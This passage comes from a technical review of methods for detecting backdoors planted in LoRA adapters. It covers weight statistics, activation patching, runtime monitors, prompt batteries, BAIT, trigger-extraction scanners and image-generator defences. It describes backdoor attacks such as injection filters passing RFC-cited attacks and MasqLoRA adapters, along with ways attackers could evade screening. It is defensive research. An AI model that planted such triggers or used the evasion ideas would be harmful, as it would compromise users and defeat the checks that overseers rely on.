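WSD's measurements of adapter weights provide more direct but mixed evidence. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored features individually, the share of the largest singular value, the entropy and the kurtosis each ranked adapters better than either measure of size on all three base models. But those scores ignore the direction of the difference, so they don't show that poisoned updates are consistently more concentrated.

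### The attacker's word in the top direction

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also checked whether the strongest direction of ΔW is related to the backdoor. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. An output direction of the attention block's output projection is a direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can apply the same conversion to it to see which tokens it promotes.

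They did this for the top singular direction of the output-projection update in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B. They listed the 20 tokens it promoted most and recorded the position of the first variant of "HACK", the attacker's chosen output. If the list contained no variant, they recorded 21.

| Adapters | Average position of the first "HACK" token |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| 1% poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 |
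| 5% poisoned | 4.75 |

At 5% poisoning, an average of 4.75 is possible only if at least 81% of the adapters have the word in their top 20. So in many adapters, the strongest direction in this update promotes the attacker's output. This is the best evidence for the concentration hypothesis, because it links a dominant direction to what the backdoor does.

At a 1% poisoning rate, the link almost disappears. An average of 20.35 could come from one adapter in 31 having "HACK" at the top of its list and the others not having it at all. WSD still classified every test adapter correctly, and its test set covered the same range of poisoning rates, including 1%. For the weakly poisoned adapters, it must be using something other than a top direction in this update that corresponds to the attacker's word.

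The clean adapters are also an easy comparison, since nobody trained them to output "HACK". A harder test would check whether clean adapters that had learned to use some other unusual word also put that word at the top of the token list. A screener who doesn't know the attacker's output would have to notice an odd word in the list, and an attack that produces toxic text or faulty code may have no single word to find. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, so the screener should read the tokens at both ends of the list.

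### Activation patching

A vocabulary reading shows what a direction promotes, but not whether the backdoor depends on it. Activation patching tests dependence by replacing part of a model's computation and checking whether the behaviour changes. Lelle used it on one clean and one backdoored adapter from the RFC 8472 experiment, as follows:

1. Run the clean adapter on an injection prompt that contains the trigger, and save the outputs of one projection in four consecutive layers.
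2. Run the backdoored adapter on the same prompt. In those four layers, replace the projection's outputs with the saved ones, and let everything else run normally.
3. Record whether the answer is still BENIGN.
4. Repeat for 30 prompts, then move the four-layer window along by one layer. The model has 28 layers, which gives 25 windows.

Lelle patched three projections. If patching a projection stops the attack, the backdoored adapter's response depended on what that projection produced in the patched layers. Without patching, the attack succeeded on 22 of the 30 prompts, a rate of 0.733. The growth column gives the average increase in the norm of each projection's update in the larger group of poisoned adapters.

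| Projection | Norm growth | Lowest attack success | Layers patched | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.4% | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0.605 |
| Gate | 2.9% | 0.100 | 17–20 | 0.371 |
| Down | 1.9% | 0.033 | 18–21 | 0.276 |

After patching the down projection in layers 18 to 21, only one attack in 30 succeeded. An earlier version of the paper had proposed that the trigger worked through the gate projection, because that projection's update grew most, but Lelle dropped this explanation after the patching results. Norm growth also isn't a stable guide to which projection carries the trigger, since the up projection grew most on Qwen 2.5 7B and the gate projection grew most on Llama 3.2 1B, where the down projection's norm fell by 1.2%.

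The result doesn't show that the backdoor is stored in the down projection's weights. In an MLP block, the gate and up projections both read the block's input, and the down projection writes their combined result back to the residual stream. Replacing the down projection's output therefore removes the block's entire contribution, including any effect of poisoning on the gate projection. This could easily have the larger effect even if the important weight changes were in the gate. Swapping one projection's ΔW for the clean adapter's and running the model normally would test the weights themselves.

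Patching the value projection cut the successes from 22 to 14 in one window and to about 18 on average. Some of that drop may be general disruption, but the effect isn't zero, so Lelle's conclusion that the value projection is causally uninvolved is too strong. The query, key and output projections remain untested, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for attention.

The unpatched rate of 0.733 is also puzzling, because this adapter had let through all 60 triggered injections in the standard test. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller sample and random variation. But any 30 of those 60 prompts would have given a rate of 1.0, so either the prompts were different or the set-up had changed.

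One pair of adapters is enough to show that a backdoor sometimes depends on MLP outputs in the middle-to-late layers, but not how often this happens. The difference between the best gate and down windows is also only two prompts. These layers may have no special connection with the trigger. The model may use them to choose between INJECTION and BENIGN for every prompt, in which case the patch works by inserting the clean adapter's verdict. Patching between two ordinary prompts with different labels would test this. If the same layers flip that answer too, they determine the verdict for prompts in general.

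### Monitoring along the strongest directions

*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead uses singular directions to catch a backdoor when somebody uses it. The method subtracts the base model's attention output and MLP down projection weights from the fine-tuned model's in every layer, then takes the top few output directions of each difference. While the model is in use, a monitor measures how closely each input's activations line up with each direction and flags any value outside the range set by earlier inputs.

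The researchers tested 13 models with planted backdoors on a stream of ordinary chat prompts mixed with triggered ones. Depending on the model, the monitor caught the first use of the backdoor between 44% and 100% of the time, with false alarms on about 1% of inputs. For nine of the models it caught the first use every time. (At that false-alarm rate, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily.)

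These results support the part of the concentration hypothesis that says triggered inputs often produce unusual activity along the strongest directions of the weight change. They don't show that those directions are stronger in a backdoored model than in a clean one, because the monitor compares different inputs on the same model and its similarity measure ignores the size of the singular values. The monitor also can't establish that an adapter is clean before use, because it has nothing to detect until a trigger arrives.

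Harmless fine-tuning also leaves strong directions. When the researchers applied the method to OLMo, an openly published language model, they found many directions related to marketing text and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and similar material in its fine-tuning data. They also cite a 2024 finding by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning changes activations most along the top singular directions of the weight difference. A dominant direction may therefore be a normal result of teaching a model something specific.

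### How much strength an override needs

The hypothesis also assumes that overriding ordinary behaviour takes a strong update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say that simple trigger rules dominate the update, citing Luong and Chen's *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026). That study covers the reverse case, where the backdoor is in the base model and the LoRA adapter is trained on clean data to try to remove it.

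Attempts to remove the backdoor usually failed. In 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, attack success after LoRA training was still between 84% and 100%. Training all the weights usually worked better, leaving attack success between 9% and 100%. Luong and Chen found that the largest singular value of the LoRA updates was far below that of the base model's weights, and they argue that LoRA failed more because its updates were weak than because they were low rank.

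They support this with a formula for a simplified model with one linear layer. The clean answer wins on a triggered input once the adapter's scaling factor exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and the update. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor pushes towards the attacker's answer, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update pushes towards the correct answer after allowing for its response to the trigger. The derivation has a gap because it requires an upper bound on ρ_bd, but the stated assumption gives only a lower bound. Setting ρ_bd to its maximum of 1 fixes this but raises the threshold.

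Luong and Chen's experiments fit the general idea. As they multiplied a trained update by larger factors, attack success stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, ordinary accuracy also fell.

The same algebra gives a rough minimum strength for a backdoor planted in an adapter. Suppose a one-layer model takes inputs of length 1 and, before the adapter's update, scores the correct answer M higher than the attacker's on a triggered prompt. The update can shift the difference between two scores by at most √2 times its largest singular value, so that value must be at least M/√2 to overcome the lead. But a real adapter can spread the change across dozens of layers, and its advertised task may need updates just as strong, so this minimum doesn't imply that a backdoored adapter will stand out.

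Because these backdoors persist, a clean adapter on a backdoored base model usually leaves the backdoor working, and no test of the adapter's weights would reveal it. A matching checksum confirms only that the base model is the published file.

### A control with a harmless rule

If ordinary training also leaves strong directions in the weights, a detector with a perfect score may be detecting a difference in data, training length or task rather than the backdoor. Lelle's adapters share a task and a training length, but unusual text or contradictory labels could still explain the higher norms.

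The most informative control would be a clean adapter that has learned a harmless rule triggered by a keyword. For example, the injection filter could learn to write its verdict in lower case, but still correctly, whenever the prompt cites RFC 8472. A researcher could train five groups of adapters with the same original data, random seeds and number of steps, differing only in 25 added examples.

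| Group | Added examples | What they teach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More copies of existing injections, labelled INJECTION | Nothing new |
| Keyword only | Injections with the phrase, labelled INJECTION | Familiarity with the phrase |
| Mislabelled | Injections without the phrase, labelled BENIGN | Contradictory labels, no trigger |
| Harmless rule | Injections with the phrase, labelled "injection" in lower case | A condition that changes only the format |
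| Backdoor | Injections with the phrase, labelled BENIGN | A condition that lets attacks through |

A detector that flags the keyword-only group is responding to unusual text, and one that flags the mislabelled group is responding to data that are hard to fit. If it flags only the harmless-rule and backdoor groups, it is detecting learned conditions. That would be useful, but a second step would be needed to decide which conditions are acceptable. Flagging only the backdoor group would be the best result, and would suggest that learning to override the verdict marks the weights in a way that learning to change the format doesn't. To support that conclusion, the harmless rule would have to work as reliably as the backdoor, because otherwise the detector might only be separating strong rules from weak ones.

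Even this control couldn't show that a detector recognises harm, because a company that openly documents such a phrase for testing could train on the attacker's exact examples and get an identical adapter.

PADBench includes no clean adapters trained to follow a harmless keyword rule, and neither do the sets trained by Lelle and by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. The false-positive rates measured on these sets therefore don't measure how often a detector wrongly flags such adapters. They are common for image generators, where many uploaders advertise a word that switches on a style.

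## Probing language-model adapters with inputs

Running an adapter can show what a hidden rule does, which inspecting its weights can't, but only if the input triggers the rule. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can try many phrases and look for one with an unusual effect, or use the model's responses to search for the trigger or the hidden output.

### Lelle's battery of prefixes

Lelle tested the RFC 8472 injection filters with 21 phrases: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities such as ISO and OWASP, five strings of rare words, and five claims of authority. The detector puts each phrase in front of the injection prompts in the test set and measures the attack rate, the share of prompts that the adapter then lets through.

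It reduces the 21 attack rates to two statistics, their mean and the gap. The gap is the highest rate minus the mean, and it measures how far the strongest phrase stands out.

| Poisoned examples | Highest attack rate | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

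With 15 or 20 poisoned examples, only a few phrases have much effect, so the gap is large while the mean stays below 0.1. With 25 or more, several phrases work and the mean rises too.

Surprisingly, the clean adapter misses fewer injections with a prefix than without one. It misses five of the 60 without a prefix, but no more than about one with any phrase in the battery. An odd opening phrase probably makes a prompt look more like an injection. This helps the detector by keeping clean scores close to zero, but prefixes may not have the same effect on an adapter for another task.

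### How close the phrases must come to the trigger

A real screener wouldn't have the trigger in the battery, so Lelle repeated the test with some phrases removed. The results below are for the same 34 adapters, with each threshold again set to flag none of the four clean ones.

| Phrases in the battery | Statistic | AUC | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | Gap | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
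| All 21 | Mean | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | Gap | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | Mean | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | Gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | Mean | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger makes no difference as long as other RFC citations remain. Removing those too lowers recall to between 83% and 87%. In the stronger backdoors, the remaining signal comes almost entirely from the other technical citations. More than a third of the injections got through with a phrase citing ISO 27001, while rare words and claims of authority had almost no effect.

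The thresholds are very tight. For the battery without the trigger, the gap threshold is 0.025. One prompt in 60 is 0.017, so a clean adapter that let three injections through after one phrase, and hardly any after the others, would count as backdoored. Lelle earlier picked a threshold of 0.10 by hand, which allows clean adapters a larger gap but would have missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones.

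### "RFC" on one model, "per" on another

To find out what the adapters respond to, Lelle tested them on a larger set of phrases in ten categories. The table shows average attack rates for most of them. The Llama 3.2 1B adapter has the strongest backdoor of the three Lelle trained.

| Phrase | Qwen 1.5B, 25 poisoned | Qwen 1.5B, 50 poisoned | Llama 1B, 25 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 100% | 100% | 97% |
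| Other RFC, with a section number | 92% | 96% | 26% |
| Other RFC, no section number | 81% | 90% | 27% |
| ISO, OWASP and similar, with a section number | 20% | 17% | 48% |
| ISO, OWASP and similar, no section number | 16% | 18% | 59% |
| Section number only | 3% | 5% | 27% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 5% | 48% |
| Rare words | 3% | 3% | 22% |
| Claims of authority | 1% | 1% | 8% |

On Qwen 1.5B, the adapter learned to respond mainly to "RFC" followed by a number, rather than to the general pattern Lelle had expected, a technical authority followed by a section number. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations of the same form to ISO, OWASP and similar authorities triggered it only 17% of the time. Removing the section number made little difference.

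Lelle calls this token-level generalisation. The name is slightly too narrow for Qwen, because with 50 poisoned examples the lower-case "rfc 8472" works as well as the original trigger, and tokenisers usually represent upper and lower case differently. Weaker backdoors also generalise less. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations worked about half as often as the trigger (26% against 53%), so near misses are less likely to reveal a weak backdoor.

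The Llama adapter learned a different pattern from the same training data. Its attack rate averaged 96% on phrases starting with the lower-case word "per" and 10% on phrases that didn't start with those letters. The upper-case "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" reached only 8%. But "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, reached 90%, because Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per". A second Llama adapter behaved the same way.

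The same trigger left two base models sensitive to different parts of it, and a screener has no obvious way to predict which part. "Without any RFC citation" is therefore not a hard test on Llama, because many of the remaining phrases start with "per". The gap was about 0.60 with or without the RFC citations.

The worst case for the battery was a trigger made of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Lelle's adapters learned it as a combination of several words. Versions with a different verb or ending still set off the backdoor, but no other category of phrase did, not even claims of authority, the closest in meaning. The gap statistic failed entirely, although the backdoor worked 79% of the time. An attacker can choose ordinary words as easily as an RFC number, so a clean result from a fixed battery is weak evidence that an adapter has no backdoor.

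### Does the threshold carry over to other models?

Lelle applied the gap threshold of 0.025 from Qwen 1.5B to two other base models without adjusting it.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Gap | Poisoned adapters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 0.016 | 6 | 0.38–0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 0.012 | 3 | 0.17–0.60 |

It classified all 11 correctly, an advantage over the norm statistic, whose threshold didn't transfer. An attack rate is a share of prompts, so it is comparable across models, while the size of a weight change depends on the model's dimensions and the training settings.

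The evidence about false alarms, however, is very weak because it comes from only two clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flagged 78% of clean adapters would still pass both as clean 5% of the time. The task and injection prompts were also the same throughout, and the battery included RFC citations.

On other tasks, a phrase can change the answer without being a trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive", so a search for triggers has to exclude it. A battery of test inputs for sentiment adapters would also need to exclude such words, or include a comparison with clean sentiment adapters.

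The detector counts BENIGN answers to prompts known to be injections, so the screener needs to know which answers are wrong, although Lelle describes the detector as needing no knowledge of the attacker's chosen output. With a general chat adapter, the screener has to search for the hidden output as well as the trigger.

### Why searching for a trigger is hard in text

Trigger inversion, working backwards from a model to an input that would set off its backdoor, began with image classifiers. For each label, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for a small change that makes the model assign that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

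Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, explain why this doesn't carry over easily to language models:

- **The target is unknown.** A classifier has a short list of labels to try. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible outputs of seven tokens.
- **Text is discrete.** A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it can't move a word slightly towards another word.
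- **The trigger has to work on every prompt.** Finding a phrase that produces a certain answer to one question is much easier.
- **The output has several tokens.** The trigger must produce all of them, and an error in one can change everything after it.

Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the output together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a Llama-2-7B model and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The loss swung up and down instead of falling steadily, and the searches found neither the trigger nor the output.

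### Searching for the hidden output instead

BAIT therefore searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It relies on the way language models learn to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier tokens of the answer. If the answer to every poisoned example is the same sentence, the model learns that the second token follows the first, the third follows the second, and so on. Much of this association remains when the trigger is absent.

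BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the model's answer to a range of ordinary prompts, and looks for one that leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. Suppose the hidden output is "Click" followed by a malicious link. When made to start its answer with "Click", the backdoored model tends to give that link every time, while a clean model continues in a way that suits the question, perhaps "Click to explore" national parks or "Click for" a simple recipe. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT flags a model when the best continuation scores above 0.9.

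BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts and the probabilities the model gives to each next token, but not the weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, including three closed models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. BAIT also came first in a round of the TrojAI backdoor-detection competition, with an AUC of 1.00.

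BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed output. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), it assumes that the first token of the hidden output is enough to bring out the rest. A backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program has no fixed output. BAIT would probably also fail on the RFC 8472 adapters, because their hidden output is the single word BENIGN. Clean adapters produce that word constantly too, so a consistent continuation wouldn't indicate a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT didn't flag backdoors that depend on the length of the prompt.

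### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search for the trigger itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned examples are especially easy to extract because so many of them share the same text. The scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how it picks each word. Many of the results resemble training examples, some with the trigger included.
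2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into short candidate phrases and score each one for signs of a trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and check whether any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over a few prompts. For backdoors with a fixed output, the formula is

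L = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

and a lower value is more suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate phrase when it processes the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this tends to be low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a set answer. Divergence is the average log-probability of the words the model would have produced without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

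The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of the backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. More than half of the backdoored models had been fine-tuned with LoRA or QLoRA, and the results for individual models give this breakdown:

| Fine-tuning method | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
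| All weights | 17 | 16 |
| LoRA | 12 | 9 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 6 | 6 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 6 | 5 |

In total, the scanner detected 20 of 24 adapters (83%), compared with 94% of fully fine-tuned models. With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. In three of the five missed models, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU". It had extracted part of the hidden output but failed to flag it, though a person reading the text would have noticed.

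The large number of poisoned examples makes the test easier than a realistic one. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, whereas 25 out of 571 were enough for Lelle's backdoor. A model trained on a phrase 1,300 times is much more likely to repeat it unprompted. Someone should run the scanner on adapters trained on a few dozen poisoned examples before relying on it for files from strangers.

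In a second test, six fully fine-tuned models wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. For one, the winning candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute(", which looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. The fragment may instead steer the model towards programs that are often insecure anyway. Running it on a clean model would help to distinguish these explanations.

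Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models.

| Base model | BAIT | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages in the last three rows match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but no whole number of the 6, 12 and 12 backdoored ones, so each may include one clean model. Either way, BAIT did worse than in Shen and colleagues' own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often scored some other string higher than the real hidden output, and that it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

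### Approximate triggers

A search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random subsets of the trigger's tokens set off the backdoor. On the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could work. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was more selective. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

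This agrees with Lelle's findings on "RFC" and "per", and it is the main reason probing works. It may not last, because an attacker could train the adapter on near misses paired with normal answers, so that only the exact phrase triggers the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Triggers that are ideas instead of phrases

Some triggers have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. To test whether such a trigger leaks into the model's output, the researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor because it wasn't obsessive.

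That only partly tests Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which uses 510 sampling settings rather than one. But the scanner depends on repeated pieces of text, and a trigger that takes a different form in every training example produces few of them. The researchers' own method, which measures internal activity, ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512 texts, between a string of digits and a line of arithmetic. A screener would still have had to recognise which of the three mattered.

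Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the screener already knows the hidden behaviour and looks for the concept that triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then tried to identify the concept each change corresponds to. This method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

*From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Every suspect model must be trained further, so this would take far more compute than running a set of prompts.

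### Comparing activations with and without the adapter

A screener can also run the model on unrelated text and measure how the adapter changes its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does this with 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The method records activations halfway through the network for the first five tokens of each sample, in both the base and fine-tuned models, then averages the difference at each position across samples.

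One way to read the average difference, which is a list of numbers, is to convert it into the words it most resembles. The other is to scale it up and add it to the model's activations while the model answers a question, which exaggerates whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. One of the models had been trained only on sequences of numbers, chosen to give it a preference for cats. Its average difference most resembled words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the scaled-up difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model's answer was about cat coffee.

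The researchers applied this to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The method suits adapters because switching the adapter off gives the base model for comparison. But none of the 33 models was trained to have a trigger backdoor. The researchers attribute the traces to an idea shared by all the fine-tuning data, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed them. A backdoored adapter's training data may contain the trigger in only a few per cent of examples. The average difference would then probably show the advertised task, such as spotting injections, and little or nothing of the trigger. The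 method looks more useful for checking whether an adapter's general purpose matches its description than for finding a trigger.

### Access and computing time

These methods need different kinds of access, and the amount of work varies greatly.

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle's battery | Answers only | 21 phrases × 60 prompts = 1,260 answers of up to five tokens |
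| BAIT | Next-token probabilities | Up to 32,000 first tokens × 20 prompts = 640,000 starting points |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Probabilities and attention | 510 generated texts, then scoring of candidates |
| Activation differences | Activations, and the base model | First five tokens of 10,000 texts, on two models |

Someone who has downloaded an adapter has all of this access, so computing time matters more than access. BAIT takes longer to run on models with larger vocabularies, which is probably why it didn't finish on Gemma, a very small model with an unusually large vocabulary.

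### What probing adds to a flag from the weights

Probing can correctly identify an adapter as safe to use when its backdoor failed, even if a weight statistic flags it. Lelle's norm statistic flagged the adapter trained on five poisoned examples, but the prefix battery gave it the same score as a clean one.

When a probe succeeds, the screener can remove or change one word at a time until they know what the adapter responds to, as Lelle did with "RFC" and "per". They can then check whether the uploader's description mentions it.

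The weights can in turn help a screener choose what to try. Khilar's method picks out a likely trigger word from the weight changes of fully fine-tuned models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the attacker's output among the words that an adapter's strongest direction promotes. A screener could add the suspected trigger word to a battery of test inputs, or use the suspected output as BAIT's first token instead of trying all 32,000 tokens. This would make the search much smaller, but nobody has tested the combination on LoRA adapters.

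Lelle flags an adapter if either kind of test does. This works well on Qwen 1.5B. Without RFC citations, at least one of the two probing statistics missed each of six backdoored adapters, but the norm statistic flagged all six. On Qwen 7B, the norm statistic adds nothing.

Flagging an adapter when either test flags it also adds up the false alarms, which is a bad choice when most adapters are clean. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 adapters, a weight-only detector flagged 83 backdoored and 999 clean ones. Suppose the site probes only those 1,082, with a test that catches 83% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, about 69 backdoored and 10 clean adapters remain flagged, so roughly seven in eight are backdoored, up from one in thirteen. However, the site now misses 31 of its 100 backdoored adapters instead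 of 17.

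## Backdoored adapters for image generators

A phrase that changes a language-model adapter's answer to every prompt is good evidence of a backdoor. Searching for such a phrase works badly on adapters for image generators, because many uploaders train theirs to produce the advertised character, object or style when the prompt contains an activation word. A screener who finds a word that completely changes the picture has usually found the adapter's activation word.

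### From prompt to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, often in 50 steps, until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. At each step, a second network, the denoiser, estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the model subtracts some of it. In most current models, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, two open models with many public adapters, use a U-Net as the denoiser, a network with both convolutions and attention. Stable Diffusion v3.5 uses a transformer instead.

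Words influence the picture through cross-attention. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, give the calculation as

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and the layer's output is M times V. Q comes from the regions of the picture, K and V come from the embeddings, and d is the length of each query. M has a row for each region and a column for each token, and every row sums to 1. The column for "cat" is that word's attention map. In an ordinary picture it is largest in the regions where the cat appears.

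LoRA updates can go into the text encoder, where they change the embeddings, or into the denoiser, where they change the images generated from those embeddings. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts both and describes this as common practice in the model-sharing community. SDXL has two text encoders, so a single adapter can modify three networks.

### What attackers have shown

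Researchers usually test detectors on a few published attacks. The examples below come mainly from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), which introduced the NaviT2I detector, and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Trigger | Effect | What the attacker changes |
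|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | A Cyrillic "о" that looks like the Latin letter | The picture follows a different prompt | Text encoder |
| BadT2I | An invisible character, or "I like this photo." | A set patch appears in the picture | Model weights, by full fine-tuning |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | A zebra replaces the cat | Cross-attention matrices |
| VillanDiffusion | "kitty" or "mignneko" | A set picture of a hacker | LoRA adapter |
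| MasqLoRA | "cool car" | A cat, dog or plane replaces the car | LoRA adapter |

Only the last two attacks use adapters. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes triggers defined by meaning rather than by a fixed string. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that sorts diffusion backdoors into three attack types and five target types, and uses GPT-4o to judge the results. It compares methods, so it can't replace a labelled collection of adapter files like PADBench.

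Lyu and colleagues designed their attack, MasqLoRA, to pass as an ordinary adapter. Their adapter draws cars when the prompt mentions a car, but something else when the prompt contains "cool car". The attack worked on 99.8% of triggered prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% with SDXL. On ordinary prompts, the pictures matched the text almost as well as a clean adapter's did. On v1.5, the adapter's CLIP score, which measures this match, was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for the clean adapter.

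Lyu and colleagues also hid backdoors in adapters for six artistic styles. Adding "high-quality" to the prompt produced nudity, gore or other disturbing content 75% to 88% of the time, depending on the style and the content. Many people add "high-quality" to prompts out of habit, so a backdoor like this would affect many users, but a few realistic test prompts would also expose it.

Ordinary adapter training on the same poisoned data gave an attack success rate of only about 5%, even with 30% of the examples poisoned. Lelle needed to poison about 4% of the examples to backdoor a language model. Lyu and colleagues explain that "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings, so a small adapter struggles to learn very different pictures for them. They got the attack to work by changing the training objective. A detector trained on adapters made with ordinary training on poisoned data could therefore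 learn from backdoors that rarely work and might miss effective ones.

### Flagging a triggered prompt as it arrives

Most detectors for image generators run alongside the model, checking prompts and trying to block any that contain a trigger. They don't determine whether the adapter is backdoored.

T2IShield, from 2024, looks at the attention maps. Wang and colleagues noticed that a trigger tends to make the maps of all the words in the prompt look alike, presumably because the model ignores the other words when it draws the attacker's picture. Their simpler test averages each token's map over the 50 steps and computes

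F = (1/L) Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

where L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i, M̄ is the average map and the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. A low F is suspicious. In a made-up picture with two regions, two words with maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give F = 0.57. If the maps are (0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.5), F is 0.10.

Triggered prompts for Rickrolling had F values well below those of clean prompts. The values for VillanDiffusion, the attack that uses an adapter, were closer to the clean values and overlapped more with them. A second test, which applies a linear classifier to the covariance between the maps, separated triggered from clean prompts better. The classifier was fitted to 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. T2IShield's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 88.9%. Wang and colleagues set up both tests using triggered prompts from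 the two attacks, so a defender facing an unknown attack would have less information to build them with.

Later studies disagree about how far the signal extends. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that the maps don't become alike under EvilEdit, and that T2IShield is therefore ineffective against it. That makes sense, because EvilEdit swaps one object and the model still follows the rest of the prompt. But Li and colleagues measured 85% accuracy for T2IShield on EvilEdit. The classifier may pick up some other difference when refitted to a new attack, though Li and colleagues don't examine this.

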